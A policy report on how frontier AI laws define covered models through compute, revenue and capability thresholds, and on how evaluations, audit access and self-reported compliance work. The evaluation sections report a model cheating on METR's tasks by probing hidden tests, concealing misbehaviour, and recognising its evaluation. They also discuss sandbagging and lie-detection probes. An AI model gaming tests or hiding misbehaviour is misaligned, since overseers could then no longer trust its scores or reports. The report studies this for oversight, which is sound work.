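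Revenue is easier to check than compute because publicly traded companies publish audited accounts, and private ones have accounts that a tax office or an investor can see. California and Illinois add together the gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates for the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. A developer with no revenue of its own therefore still counts as "large" if its parent company's revenue is high enough.

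The revenue threshold takes effect late, however. A developer whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2027 does not count as a large developer until 2028, even if it releases its most dangerous model before then. Revenue also indicates what a company can afford and is only loosely related to what its models can do. A research company with billions of dollars from investors and no product would stay below the threshold.

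The European Commission can designate a model as subject to the EU's stricter rules if it judges that the model's capabilities or impact match those of models above the compute threshold. Exceeding that threshold, 10^25 floating-point operations, only creates a presumption that the stricter rules apply, which the provider may contest. Designation could cover a dangerous model that took little computing power to train, and it settles whether a model is covered without an audit of the training logs. But officials can use it only after the model exists and they have learned enough about it to justify a decision.

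### How many models and companies are covered

The EU threshold covers more models than the American one, and both will cover many more as computing gets cheaper. When *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* was published, models above 10^25 operations included GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Llama 3.1 405B, and no known model had passed 10^26. A law-firm note on Mondaq reports that a handful had passed 10^26 by July 2026, and cites a projection of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The note attributes the projection only to "analysts", so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But growth on that scale has happened before. Two models had passed 10^23 operations in 2017, and more than 200 had by the time of the institute's article.

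Any such count is partly guesswork, because many developers do not publish their training compute. If outside estimates are accurate to within a factor of two, a model estimated at 7 × 10^25 could be anywhere from 3.5 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. When only a handful of models are known to exceed the threshold, two or three uncertain cases change the count considerably.

There must be fewer companies than models, since one developer may train several. The first official count of companies may come from Illinois. From January 2027, large frontier developers there must file a yearly disclosure statement naming the company and its main owners, and the state's emergency management agency must publish a list of those that have filed. A company that fails to file risks a $1,000 daily penalty. The list will show which companies accept that the law covers them, and a competitor or journalist may notice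 which are missing.

If the 2030 projection is roughly right, a threshold of 10^26 operations will by then no longer distinguish frontier models from the rest. The California Legislature said in SB 53 that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the leaders. To exempt those companies, California would have to rely mostly on its revenue threshold, and the EU has no such threshold.

### The case for compute as a first filter

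Supporters of compute thresholds mostly defend them as an easy way to decide which models to examine more closely. On this view, evaluators then determine what those models can do, and nobody has to test the thousands of small models that are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Models trained with more compute have consistently made fewer prediction errors, and their practical abilities have also improved, but less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and scores rose well above chance only at about 2 × 10^22 training operations. Some researchers attribute sudden jumps like this to how tests are scored, because a test that accepts only exact answers hides partial progress. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* replies that an exact answer is often what matters. A model that can give an attacker working instructions is dangerous even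 if it gained that ability gradually.

A compute threshold is also hard to avoid, because a developer that uses less computing power will usually get a weaker model. A company that can pay for a large training run can probably afford to write a safety report. Evaluations are better evidence of danger, but they come later, and different testers can get different results.

Bommasani and colleagues also regard thresholds as imperfect but necessary. They advise governments to be ready to replace the measure itself, as well as the number, when it stops serving its purpose.

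### What training compute misses

The case for compute thresholds is weakest for small, specialised models. Researchers who redirected MegaSyn, a drug-design tool, to look for poisons got tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took very little compute compared with large language models. President Biden's 2023 executive order therefore set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The three state acts have no equivalent and cover only general-purpose models. A separate threshold would also be hard to enforce, because an inspector would have to establish how much of the training data was biological.

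*Distillation* weakens the link between compute and ability in general-purpose models too. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model acquires some of the large one's abilities at a fraction of the cost. The EU rule partly addresses this by counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. New York's first text went further and covered models distilled from a frontier model once their own compute cost passed $5 million, but the state dropped this provision when it adopted California's definition. A developer that distils a competitor's model without permission is harder to deal with, because the competitor did most of the computing.

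Fine-tuning and better prompting can also raise a model's abilities with little extra compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports gains from such methods equivalent to 5 to 30 times more training compute. Counting the operations used in fine-tuning hardly helps if a small number of them produces a large gain, so the article suggests a safety margin instead. To cover every model that could be improved to match one trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold would have to fall to 2 × 10^25 for a fivefold gain, or about 3 × 10^24 for a thirtyfold one. The second figure is below the EU's threshold and would cover a great many ordinary models.

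The objection that has gained the most force recently is that the EU and US thresholds do not count computing power used after training. A model can do better on a hard problem if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that might take 10^26 training operations if the model answered at once, but only 10^24 if it could do much more work on each answer. Ansari still considers training compute useful for preliminary screening, but thinks separate rules are needed for models in use.

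Those rules would be hard to enforce. A training run is one large job by one company, whereas millions of people may use the finished model, on many providers' machines or on their own. Ansari finds that 15 of 20 possible technical controls on models in use already have a commercial basis, but none of the 20 is adequate against a state-level operator determined to defeat it. Monitoring individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run.

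These objections cast considerable doubt on the idea that a model below the threshold is safe, but less on the case for examining the models above it, which are still among the most capable. Compute is a reasonable way to choose which models to examine first, provided that the law can cover a dangerous model below the threshold in some other way. The EU can do this by designating the model, while the states would have to amend their acts.

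### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) proposes making the developer the main target of regulation. The law would cover a company because of a characteristic of the business, such as its annual spending on AI research and development, rather than because one of its models passed a technical threshold.

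They point out that many of the risks depend on how a company behaves across all its work. A developer may have dozens of models, change them continually and keep its strongest ones for internal use. How well it protects their weights from theft depends on the company's security. A spending threshold also avoids the argument about which operations count, because spending on training, synthetic data and longer reasoning all counts equally.

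Spending has some of the advantages of revenue for an outsider trying to verify it. Companies already record it for investors and tax authorities, and falsifying those accounts is risky even without an AI law. But "AI research and development" has no clear boundary. A company could classify the same engineers as research staff or product staff, so a legislature would need accounting rules to determine which classification applied.

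A small company with a dangerous model would escape a law based entirely on spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that the most serious risks are likely to appear first at the largest developers, and that such a law is partly meant to spare small companies. This argument is persuasive while frontier development is extremely expensive, but becomes less so as the cost of a given level of ability falls. A company-based law would also need a way to decide which of a company's models require testing.

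The three state acts already combine the approaches by using a compute threshold to determine which developers they cover and revenue to determine how heavy those developers' duties are. Michigan's 12-month spending test is closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal. It would cover the well-funded research company with no product if that company spent its money on computing.

### Which way to move the threshold, and who should do it

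Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that found this improvement equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. If that continues, a developer could match a September 2025 model trained with 10^26 operations by using about 6 × 10^24 operations three years later. Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of four to five each year up to May 2024, according to the same article. At that rate, the largest runs would become 64 to 125 times larger over three years.

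These trends push the threshold in opposite directions. To keep covering the same level of ability after three years, a legislature would have to lower the threshold from 10^26 to about 6 × 10^24. To keep covering only the leading models, it would have to raise the threshold to between 6 × 10^27 and 1.3 × 10^28, at least a thousand times higher than the lowered one. Neither trend is certain to continue, but a legislature cannot sensibly update the number until it has decided which of these two goals it is pursuing.

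California has mostly chosen to move its threshold with the most advanced models. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend definitions that apply to models "at the frontier". Models with abilities that looked alarming in 2025 could therefore become cheap to develop and fall outside the law. The legislature acknowledged in the act that smaller or less advanced developers might need further legislation. In Europe, the AI Act mentions more efficient methods as a reason to adjust its threshold, which would suggest lowering it. Erben and colleagues, whose work Ansari cites, instead recommend raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it regularly.

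Some researchers would define the threshold in "effective compute", which adjusts for better methods much as economists adjust prices for inflation. The threshold would then correspond to a constant level of ability and would not need repeated changes. But researchers have not agreed on how to calculate effective compute, and the result would depend on which performance test they used.

The laws also differ in who can change the threshold. The European Commission can do so through a delegated act, which amends details of a law without a full legislative process, but the European Parliament and the member states can block the change. SB 1047 would have given a state body similar authority. California's Department of Technology can only make recommendations, and the Illinois agency may propose changes in its yearly reports from 2029. In both states, changing the threshold requires a new law.

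Legislatures can sometimes act quickly. New York replaced the whole RAISE Act, including its definition of a frontier model, in under three months. Lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026 and the governor signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. But they had negotiated the deal before the first version became law. A change that developers oppose could take much longer, which would make it more valuable for officials to have the power to act on their own. A fixed timetable for reviews should also help, since a survey of US federal agencies found that they were more likely to review their rules when they had a set interval for doing so.

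SB 53 directs California's officials to aim for definitions that are simple, verifiable and usable by a developer before training, and they will have trouble meeting all of these criteria at once. Training compute is available early but hard for outsiders to verify, while revenue is easier to verify but available later. To keep compute and make it verifiable, the department could recommend that developers file their calculation with the state and keep the training logs and cloud bills that support it.

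## What evaluations can prove about a capability threshold

Training logs and company accounts can help a state decide which developers to examine, but they don't record what a model can do. To find out whether a model has reached a capability threshold, somebody has to test it and interpret the results. Developers already do this under their own safety frameworks, and the decisions that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 show how much judgement it takes to decide whether a model meets a threshold as written.

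The evaluator first defines the ability and chooses tasks that should reveal it. The next step is *elicitation*, which means drawing out the model's best performance. The evaluator then scores the results and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. A mistake at any step can reverse that decision.

### Defining the ability

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, sets thresholds called High and Critical for several kinds of dangerous ability. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can do either of these things:

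- find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks of every severity, without human help
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal

These conditions are fairly specific because they describe what a model does alone, not how much it helps someone. A court would still have to decide how many systems are "many" and which are "critical". In tests led by human experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and in an operating system. It escaped the browser's sandbox (the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer) and gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account. Those results are serious, but a developer contesting the verdict could argue that two systems are not "many".

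Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model with CB-1 capabilities can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which normally take rare expertise to design. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and it later treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model too. It had reached the same conclusion about the earlier Claude Mythos 5, but called that judgement much less clear than those for previous models. It thought that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

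Anthropic had reworded CB-2 shortly before. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, the old wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams backed by experts. Under the new wording, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but a model that significantly helps a well-resourced team sounds closer to the old threshold than to the new one, so the rewording may have determined the outcome for Mythos 5.

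### Tasks that stand in for the danger

Evaluators can't test a model by having it help build a real weapon, so they use safer tasks that need similar skills. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on tests and safeguards released with the model, describes how the company does this for biology. OpenAI defines High capability as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It hypothesizes that novices mainly lack laboratory skill, especially the unwritten know-how that lets a scientist work out why an experiment failed. It therefore gives the model four sets of questions about laboratory work and compares its scores with human experts' scores.

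| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds once OpenAI counted refusals as successes, and OpenAI treats the model as High as a precaution. The results hardly support a stronger claim, because a model that explains failed experiments better than experts do might still be unable to guide a novice through a real experiment. OpenAI accepts that studies of people doing laboratory work could change its conclusion.

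The thresholds also depend on small groups of people. Each one, except the threshold for the tacit-knowledge test, is roughly the 80th percentile of the experts' scores. The TroubleshootingBench threshold comes from only 12 scientists, so it depends largely on how the third- and fourth-best of them happened to score.

OpenAI has a separate set of tests for Critical capability in biology, which concerns new threats. Three of the four tests use unpublished laboratory results, so the model is unlikely to have memorised those answers. Astra scored below the threshold on all four. On one, which involves predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI chose that threshold after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admits that it was difficult to set. The task is more limited than designing something new, so OpenAI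 reasons that a model that does badly on it probably can't do the harder task either. That inference is sensible only if the model performed as well as it could on the test.

### Drawing out the model's best performance

OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on what Astra can do. Better prompts, further training, a longer attempt or different *scaffolding* (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work) might reveal more. Safety training can also lower scores, because a model that refuses a dangerous question gets no credit even if it could have answered correctly. For the Critical biology tests, OpenAI therefore also used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse.

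A model's score also depends on how much time and computing it gets. The *Review of the CB risk determination* for Claude Mythos 5.1, an outside assessment of Anthropic's published evidence, examines a task on modelling and designing RNA sequences. Human participants had two to three hours. The model had a graphics processor, up to two hours of tool use and a million tokens, worth about $50. The reviewers estimate that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, and they worry that a larger budget would have raised the model's score. Ten times as many tokens would have cost about $500, a small expense for an evaluation of weapons risk.

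The reviewers still agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2. They were more concerned that most of the case depended on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic also had not disclosed any outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities. The reviewers could therefore check whether the published evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion, but not whether that evidence was complete.

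### How scoring changes the result

Astra's score of 63.3% on the tacit-knowledge test is equivalent to 38 correct answers out of 60. OpenAI then counted as successes another 16 questions that the model had refused or only partly answered, which raised the total to 54. The threshold was 48, so Astra reached it only if it could have answered at least ten of those 16 questions correctly.

Random variation affects this score less than the treatment of refusals does. With 60 questions, the usual margin of error around 63.3% is about 12 percentage points either way, whereas the treatment of refusals moves the score by 27 points. Asking more questions would reduce the margin of error but not the uncertainty about how to count refusals.

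METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, found a much larger effect when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. METR gives a model software tasks and estimates its *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions to get information about the secret tests that would grade it, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

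| How METR counts an attempt that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

An invented example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If METR drops the four cheating attempts, the rate is three out of six, or 50%. Dropping attempts also leaves less evidence. In the real evaluation, doing so removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate has such a wide interval.

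If a law's duties began at a time horizon of 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below the threshold under METR's standard method and above it under either alternative. Even the standard method would not settle the case, because its interval runs from 5 to 40 hours. Both the state and the developer would struggle to prove which side of the threshold the model was on.

How to count cheating depends on what the law is meant to prevent. A test of whether a model can do a long software project honestly should count cheating as failure, while a test of hacking ability might count breaking into the grading system as a worrying success. METR's evaluators did not consider any of the three numbers robust. They concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, but they based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores provided by OpenAI.

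Scores can also be too high for reasons unrelated to cheating. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but its training data may have included the flaws. On one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one it remembered. OpenAI then built a version with 20 flaws that researchers had only recently disclosed. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and discovered two previously unknown flaws. Astra couldn't have remembered those two, so finding them is much better evidence for the Critical designation than the perfect score.

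### Why failing to find an ability proves little

Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task, but only in 0.3% of attempts. If attempts are independent, evaluators who try 50 times have an 86% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who tries 1,000 times, and can tell when an attempt has worked, has a 95% chance of at least one success. The evaluators could truthfully report that the model failed every time, but a regulator would be wrong to conclude from this that the model was safe.

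The value of a negative result depends on how often the test would find the ability if it were there. If a regulator initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and a test that detects it 60% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls only to 15%. With a test that detects it 90% of the time, the chance falls to 4%. Developers publish their models' scores, but a court would also need the detection rate, which is rarely available.

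The detection rate is even harder to judge when a model recognises a test, because the model might behave more cautiously than it would in use, or do worse on purpose. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model had tried to conceal misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that the behaviour was so easy to see, because that suggested OpenAI would notice something worse. But if a later model misbehaved less, METR could not easily tell whether the model had improved or had learned to avoid detection. METR thinks an ordinary evaluation before release cannot answer this question, and that answering it would take deep access to a company's internal systems.

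Tests can also overstate a model's ability by leaking information about the answer. One of OpenAI's protein tests gave Astra five candidate molecules and asked which would bind to a target, without revealing that only one would. Some development versions of Astra inferred this from a label in the test software containing the words "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test. The released version of Astra scored 0% on it, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%, so Astra's low score may reflect the test as much as the model's ability.

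### Black-box and white-box access

Evaluators with *black-box* access can query a model and see its answers. With *white-box* access, they can also examine its internal workings, including its *activations*, the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al., 2026) places *grey-box* access between the two. It gives evaluators a limited view of the activations and may let them fine-tune the model on their own data.

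Charnock and colleagues describe two obstacles for outsiders who test the public version of a model. Guardrails can hide the model's capabilities, and query limits can prevent evaluators from collecting enough results to be statistically meaningful. Access to the model's written reasoning can help evaluators distinguish a refusal or a poor effort from a real lack of ability.

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access was insufficient for rigorous audits, and researchers have continued to debate this. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites their argument alongside a claim from the same year that black-box access is a necessary minimum, and work suggesting that the right level depends on the question. These positions are mostly compatible. One exercise supports deeper access. Researchers gave a model a hidden objective, and a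 team with the model's weights and training data discovered it, while a team that could only query the model did not. But other researchers found that lie detectors with white-box access were only slightly better than those without it.

Companies resist deeper access because it could expose trade secrets and personal data. Black-box access has risks for them too, since outsiders have used ordinary queries to extract training data and copy models' abilities.

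Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, replace the choice between black-box and white-box evaluation with four levels of assurance. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues think neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. For now, a regulator should assume that the accuracy of an evaluation report depends on the developer's honesty with the evaluators.

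White-box access would not have solved every problem. OpenAI gave METR access to the finished GPT-5.6 Sol, to a version without guardrails, and to the model's raw reasoning. METR could see that the model was cheating, but could not tell from this which of the three estimates to use.

### Testing how much access, data and compute matter

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much an auditor gains from access compared with data and compute. In their experiments, *data* means the number of queries or responses the auditor can use, and *compute* means the size of the neural network, called a probe, that analyses them. They trained a probe with each combination of access, data and compute, then checked its accuracy on cases with known answers. They ran every combination 64 times to separate real effects from luck. Two resources can replace each other if a probe with more of one and less of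 the other is equally accurate.

They did this for three kinds of audit.

| Audit task | Models under audit | Data | Size of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 parameters |
| Detecting whether a developer swapped a model's response | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 parameters |
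| Detecting whether a language model is lying | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

The first task was to measure unequal treatment, defined as the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Larger probes reduced the error in the estimate by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see. With 100 queries and a large probe, black-box estimates were accurate enough that further access added little.

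An auditor who queries a model on a company's servers has to trust that the response is to the query they sent. In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes returned the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues chose the substitute input to be as similar as possible to the real one while still reversing the model's prediction.

The probe's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen fake response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives a score of 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. A probe given only the predictions stayed at about 0.5, however much data or compute it had. Adding the model's raw score for each prediction improved the result by 0.08 on average, and adding the layer of the network nearest the output improved it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably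 because it retained information about the input that later layers had lost.

Even with complete access to the layers, the score averaged only about 0.7 across all budgets. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but larger probes rarely did. In this task, neither more data nor more compute could replace access.

The third task was to detect lies. It used existing transcripts in which a language model judged whether a statement was true, in some cases under instructions to deceive the user. The probe received the question and the reply, but not those instructions, and had to classify the reply as a lie or not. Goyal and colleagues had about 450 statements for each model and kept 30% for testing.

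Access to the layer nearest the output raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Extra data could replace some of that access, but only in large amounts. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the layers, compared with 0.92 with one layer and only 100 transcripts. With one layer and 3,000 transcripts, it scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger, with all 3,000 transcripts, raised the score by at most 0.035.

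Results differed a good deal across the four models. Using only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Full access raised the score by 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model on which more data could make up for the missing layers. If a law set a single access requirement based on tests of Gemma, auditors of Mistral might get too little access.

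Goyal and colleagues then tested the probes on a kind of lie that the probes had not been trained on. In one set, the model denied knowing something after the user stated a harmful purpose. In another, it changed its usual answer under similar pressure, and in a third, it contradicted an established description of itself. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For the changed answers, it fell to 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing.

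More access and more data sometimes made these results worse, probably because the probes had learned to recognise features of the original lies, perhaps traces of the instruction to deceive, instead of features common to lies in general. Larger probes did slightly better on the new lies, by 0.03 on average.

Even the score of 0.98 would be weak proof that a particular reply was a lie. Suppose 100 in every 10,000 replies are lies, and the probe's ratings of lies and honest replies form two equally wide bell curves, with the cut-off halfway between their peaks. The probe would catch 93 of the lies but also flag about 725 honest replies, so roughly eight in nine flags would be false. An investigator could reasonably use the flags to decide which records to read, but a court should not treat a flag as proof of a lie.

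The experiments have considerable limits as a guide to frontier AI audits. The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each, and the auditors were simulated networks that had learned from thousands of labelled examples. A human auditor would rarely have that many examples, but could follow up a suspicious answer, which the probes could not. Many of the headline comparisons also use whichever of the 64 runs scored best on the test cases. This probably overstates the results, since a real auditor could not know which run was best. However, Goyal and colleagues point out that better methods might get more from the same resources.

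None of the tasks measured a dangerous ability. The finding that compute helps little concerns the size of the auditor's probe, so it does not justify a small budget for testing what a model can do. Capability tests use compute mostly to give the model more attempts and more time to reason, which the RNA task suggests could matter a lot.

The experiments show that a general right to "access" would be badly specified. Goyal and colleagues recommend deciding how much access, data and compute each kind of audit needs. Access is the priority for a regulator worried that a developer is supplying false answers. A regulator measuring unequal treatment may need only permission to send more queries, which a company will probably object to less.

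### Could a statute name a capability threshold?

A positive evaluation can be strong evidence that a model has crossed a capability threshold. If a model finds an unknown software flaw and writes a working attack, an expert can repeat the attack and the software's maintainers can confirm the flaw. Astra found two flaws, and OpenAI has been reporting them to the maintainers. A court would still want to know whether a person guided the model, but it should be able to tell from the test logs.

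A negative evaluation shows only that certain people, with a certain budget, failed to elicit the ability from one version of the model. Its weight also depends on who controlled the evidence. METR says OpenAI reviewed its findings to protect confidential information, and that the review did not change METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR warns against treating its work as formal oversight. An audit law could give evaluators stronger rights, and a court could order access during a lawsuit, but failing to find an ability still would not prove that the model lacks it.

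A legislature could define a capability threshold in words, as developers do, and leave courts to interpret terms like "many" and "critical". Naming a test and a score would be much clearer, but tests go out of date quickly. OpenAI has retired both tests it used for High capability in cybersecurity because models had mastered them, and it may retire two of the four biology tests for the same reason. A developer could also train its model to do badly on a test named in law.

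A statute would probably work better if it described the ability and had an agency publish the test conditions, with the power to replace them. The agency would need to specify which version of the model evaluators must test, how much time and money they must spend on elicitation, and how to count refusals and cheating. The three METR estimates show that a threshold hardly has a fixed meaning without a rule for counting refusals and cheating.

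Anthropic's February 2026 policy shifts emphasis from ruling capabilities in or out to overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2* of an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card. That is a reasonable response to ambiguous evidence, but an overall assessment is harder to use in a statute. The law must specify when a duty begins, and an overall assessment gives the company more room to decide that itself.

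OpenAI's handling of Astra suggests another trigger, which is a developer's inability to rule out that a model has reached the threshold. OpenAI announced that it was in this position with Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August 2026, 25 days before the Critical designation. Without waiting for a final answer, it paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

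A law could work the same way by requiring safeguards whenever a developer cannot rule out a dangerous ability. Careful testing would then be the developer's best chance of avoiding the safeguards. If duties began only after someone had demonstrated the ability, a developer could avoid them by testing badly. The law would burden some harmless models, perhaps most of the strongest ones. By the reasoning behind the cut-off formula, that is worth accepting when a missed model could do far more damage than an unnecessary safeguard. That condition is easy to believe for biological weapons, but much less obvious for a model that can only complete long software projects.

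## Self-declared compliance in California and New York

California and New York require each large developer to write its own capability thresholds, publish them and keep to them. Neither state has set a capability threshold in law, and both rely mostly on developers to disclose whether they have complied.

### What a developer writes, publishes and sends

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) centers on a safety framework, which the act calls a "frontier AI framework". A large developer must publish, implement and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the safeguards that follow from test results, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models inside the company.

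The act does not name any ability, test or score that a capability threshold must include. One company might add safeguards once a model can give a novice meaningful help with a known weapon, while another waits until the model can replace a leading expert, and both would comply. A developer can also change its own threshold. It must publish and justify a material change within 30 days, but no official has to approve it. A change like Anthropic's rewording of CB-2 would be lawful if published and explained.

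Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need only give basic facts, such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card counts as a transparency report if it contains this information. The duty begins when the developer makes the model available to a third party for use, so a model that stays inside the company needs no report.

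A large developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if the law behind a duty of this kind sets no minimum for the assessment, a developer can reduce what it has to report by assessing less.

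Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The act has no other record-keeping rule, so it does not require anyone to keep training logs or raw test results, the records an investigator would most want to see.

### What the Attorney General must prove

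Only large developers face penalties, so the Attorney General would have to show that the company had passed both the compute and revenue thresholds before proving any of four breaches.

| Breach | What the state has to show | Where the evidence probably is |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or incomplete document | The developer did not publish or send a required document, or left out a required part | The company's website and the state's own files |
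| False or misleading statement | A statement about catastrophic risk, or about following the framework, was materially false or misleading | Test results and internal messages |
| Unreported incident | The event met the legal definition and the developer missed the deadline | The developer's logs, and perhaps the victim's |
| Failure to follow the framework | The framework contained a definite commitment and the developer broke it | Internal records and staff |

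The act sets no special standard of proof for these cases, so the ordinary civil standard presumably applies. Outsiders can find many breaches of the first kind online, but the other three usually require evidence from inside the company.

A false statement is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a developer announces that its model cannot give serious help with a biological weapon, and outside tests later show that it can. If the developer had tested the model carefully and found no such ability, the state would probably lose. If its evaluators had warned in a memo that the tests were too weak to support the announcement, the statement might be sincere but unreasonable, and the state could win. The state's case would depend on that memo, so it would first have to find out that the memo existed.

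It is easier to prove that a developer broke its own framework if the framework is precise. A court can apply a commitment such as "We test every model for biological risk before release", but "We consider appropriate testing" is almost impossible to violate. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that a company could lawfully write that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant. A developer that wants to avoid penalties therefore has a reason to promise little, in vague terms, although customers and critics can read the framework.

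### What employees can tell the state

A memo like that would most likely come from an employee. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power over them or power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report.

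These protections leave out many people with useful information. The engineer who runs the computing cluster and knows how much computing power training used may have no responsibility for safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a breach, but without the special rules in SB 53. An earlier version of the bill would also have stopped developers from silencing outside firms they hired to assess catastrophic risk. The legislature removed the protections for contractors, so an outside tester has less legal protection than an employee who finds the same problem.

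### Where New York differs

New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the Assembly version of the amendments, copies most of California's duties and its exception for good-faith statements. The main differences affect how much the state can find out.

| Subject | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Detail in the framework | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail", how the developer "handles" each subject |
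| Agency | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | The developer may choose another reasonable one | The office must agree to any change |
| Registration | None | A disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| New reporting duties | Need a new law | The office can adopt them by regulation |
| Whistleblowers | Special protections | None in the act |

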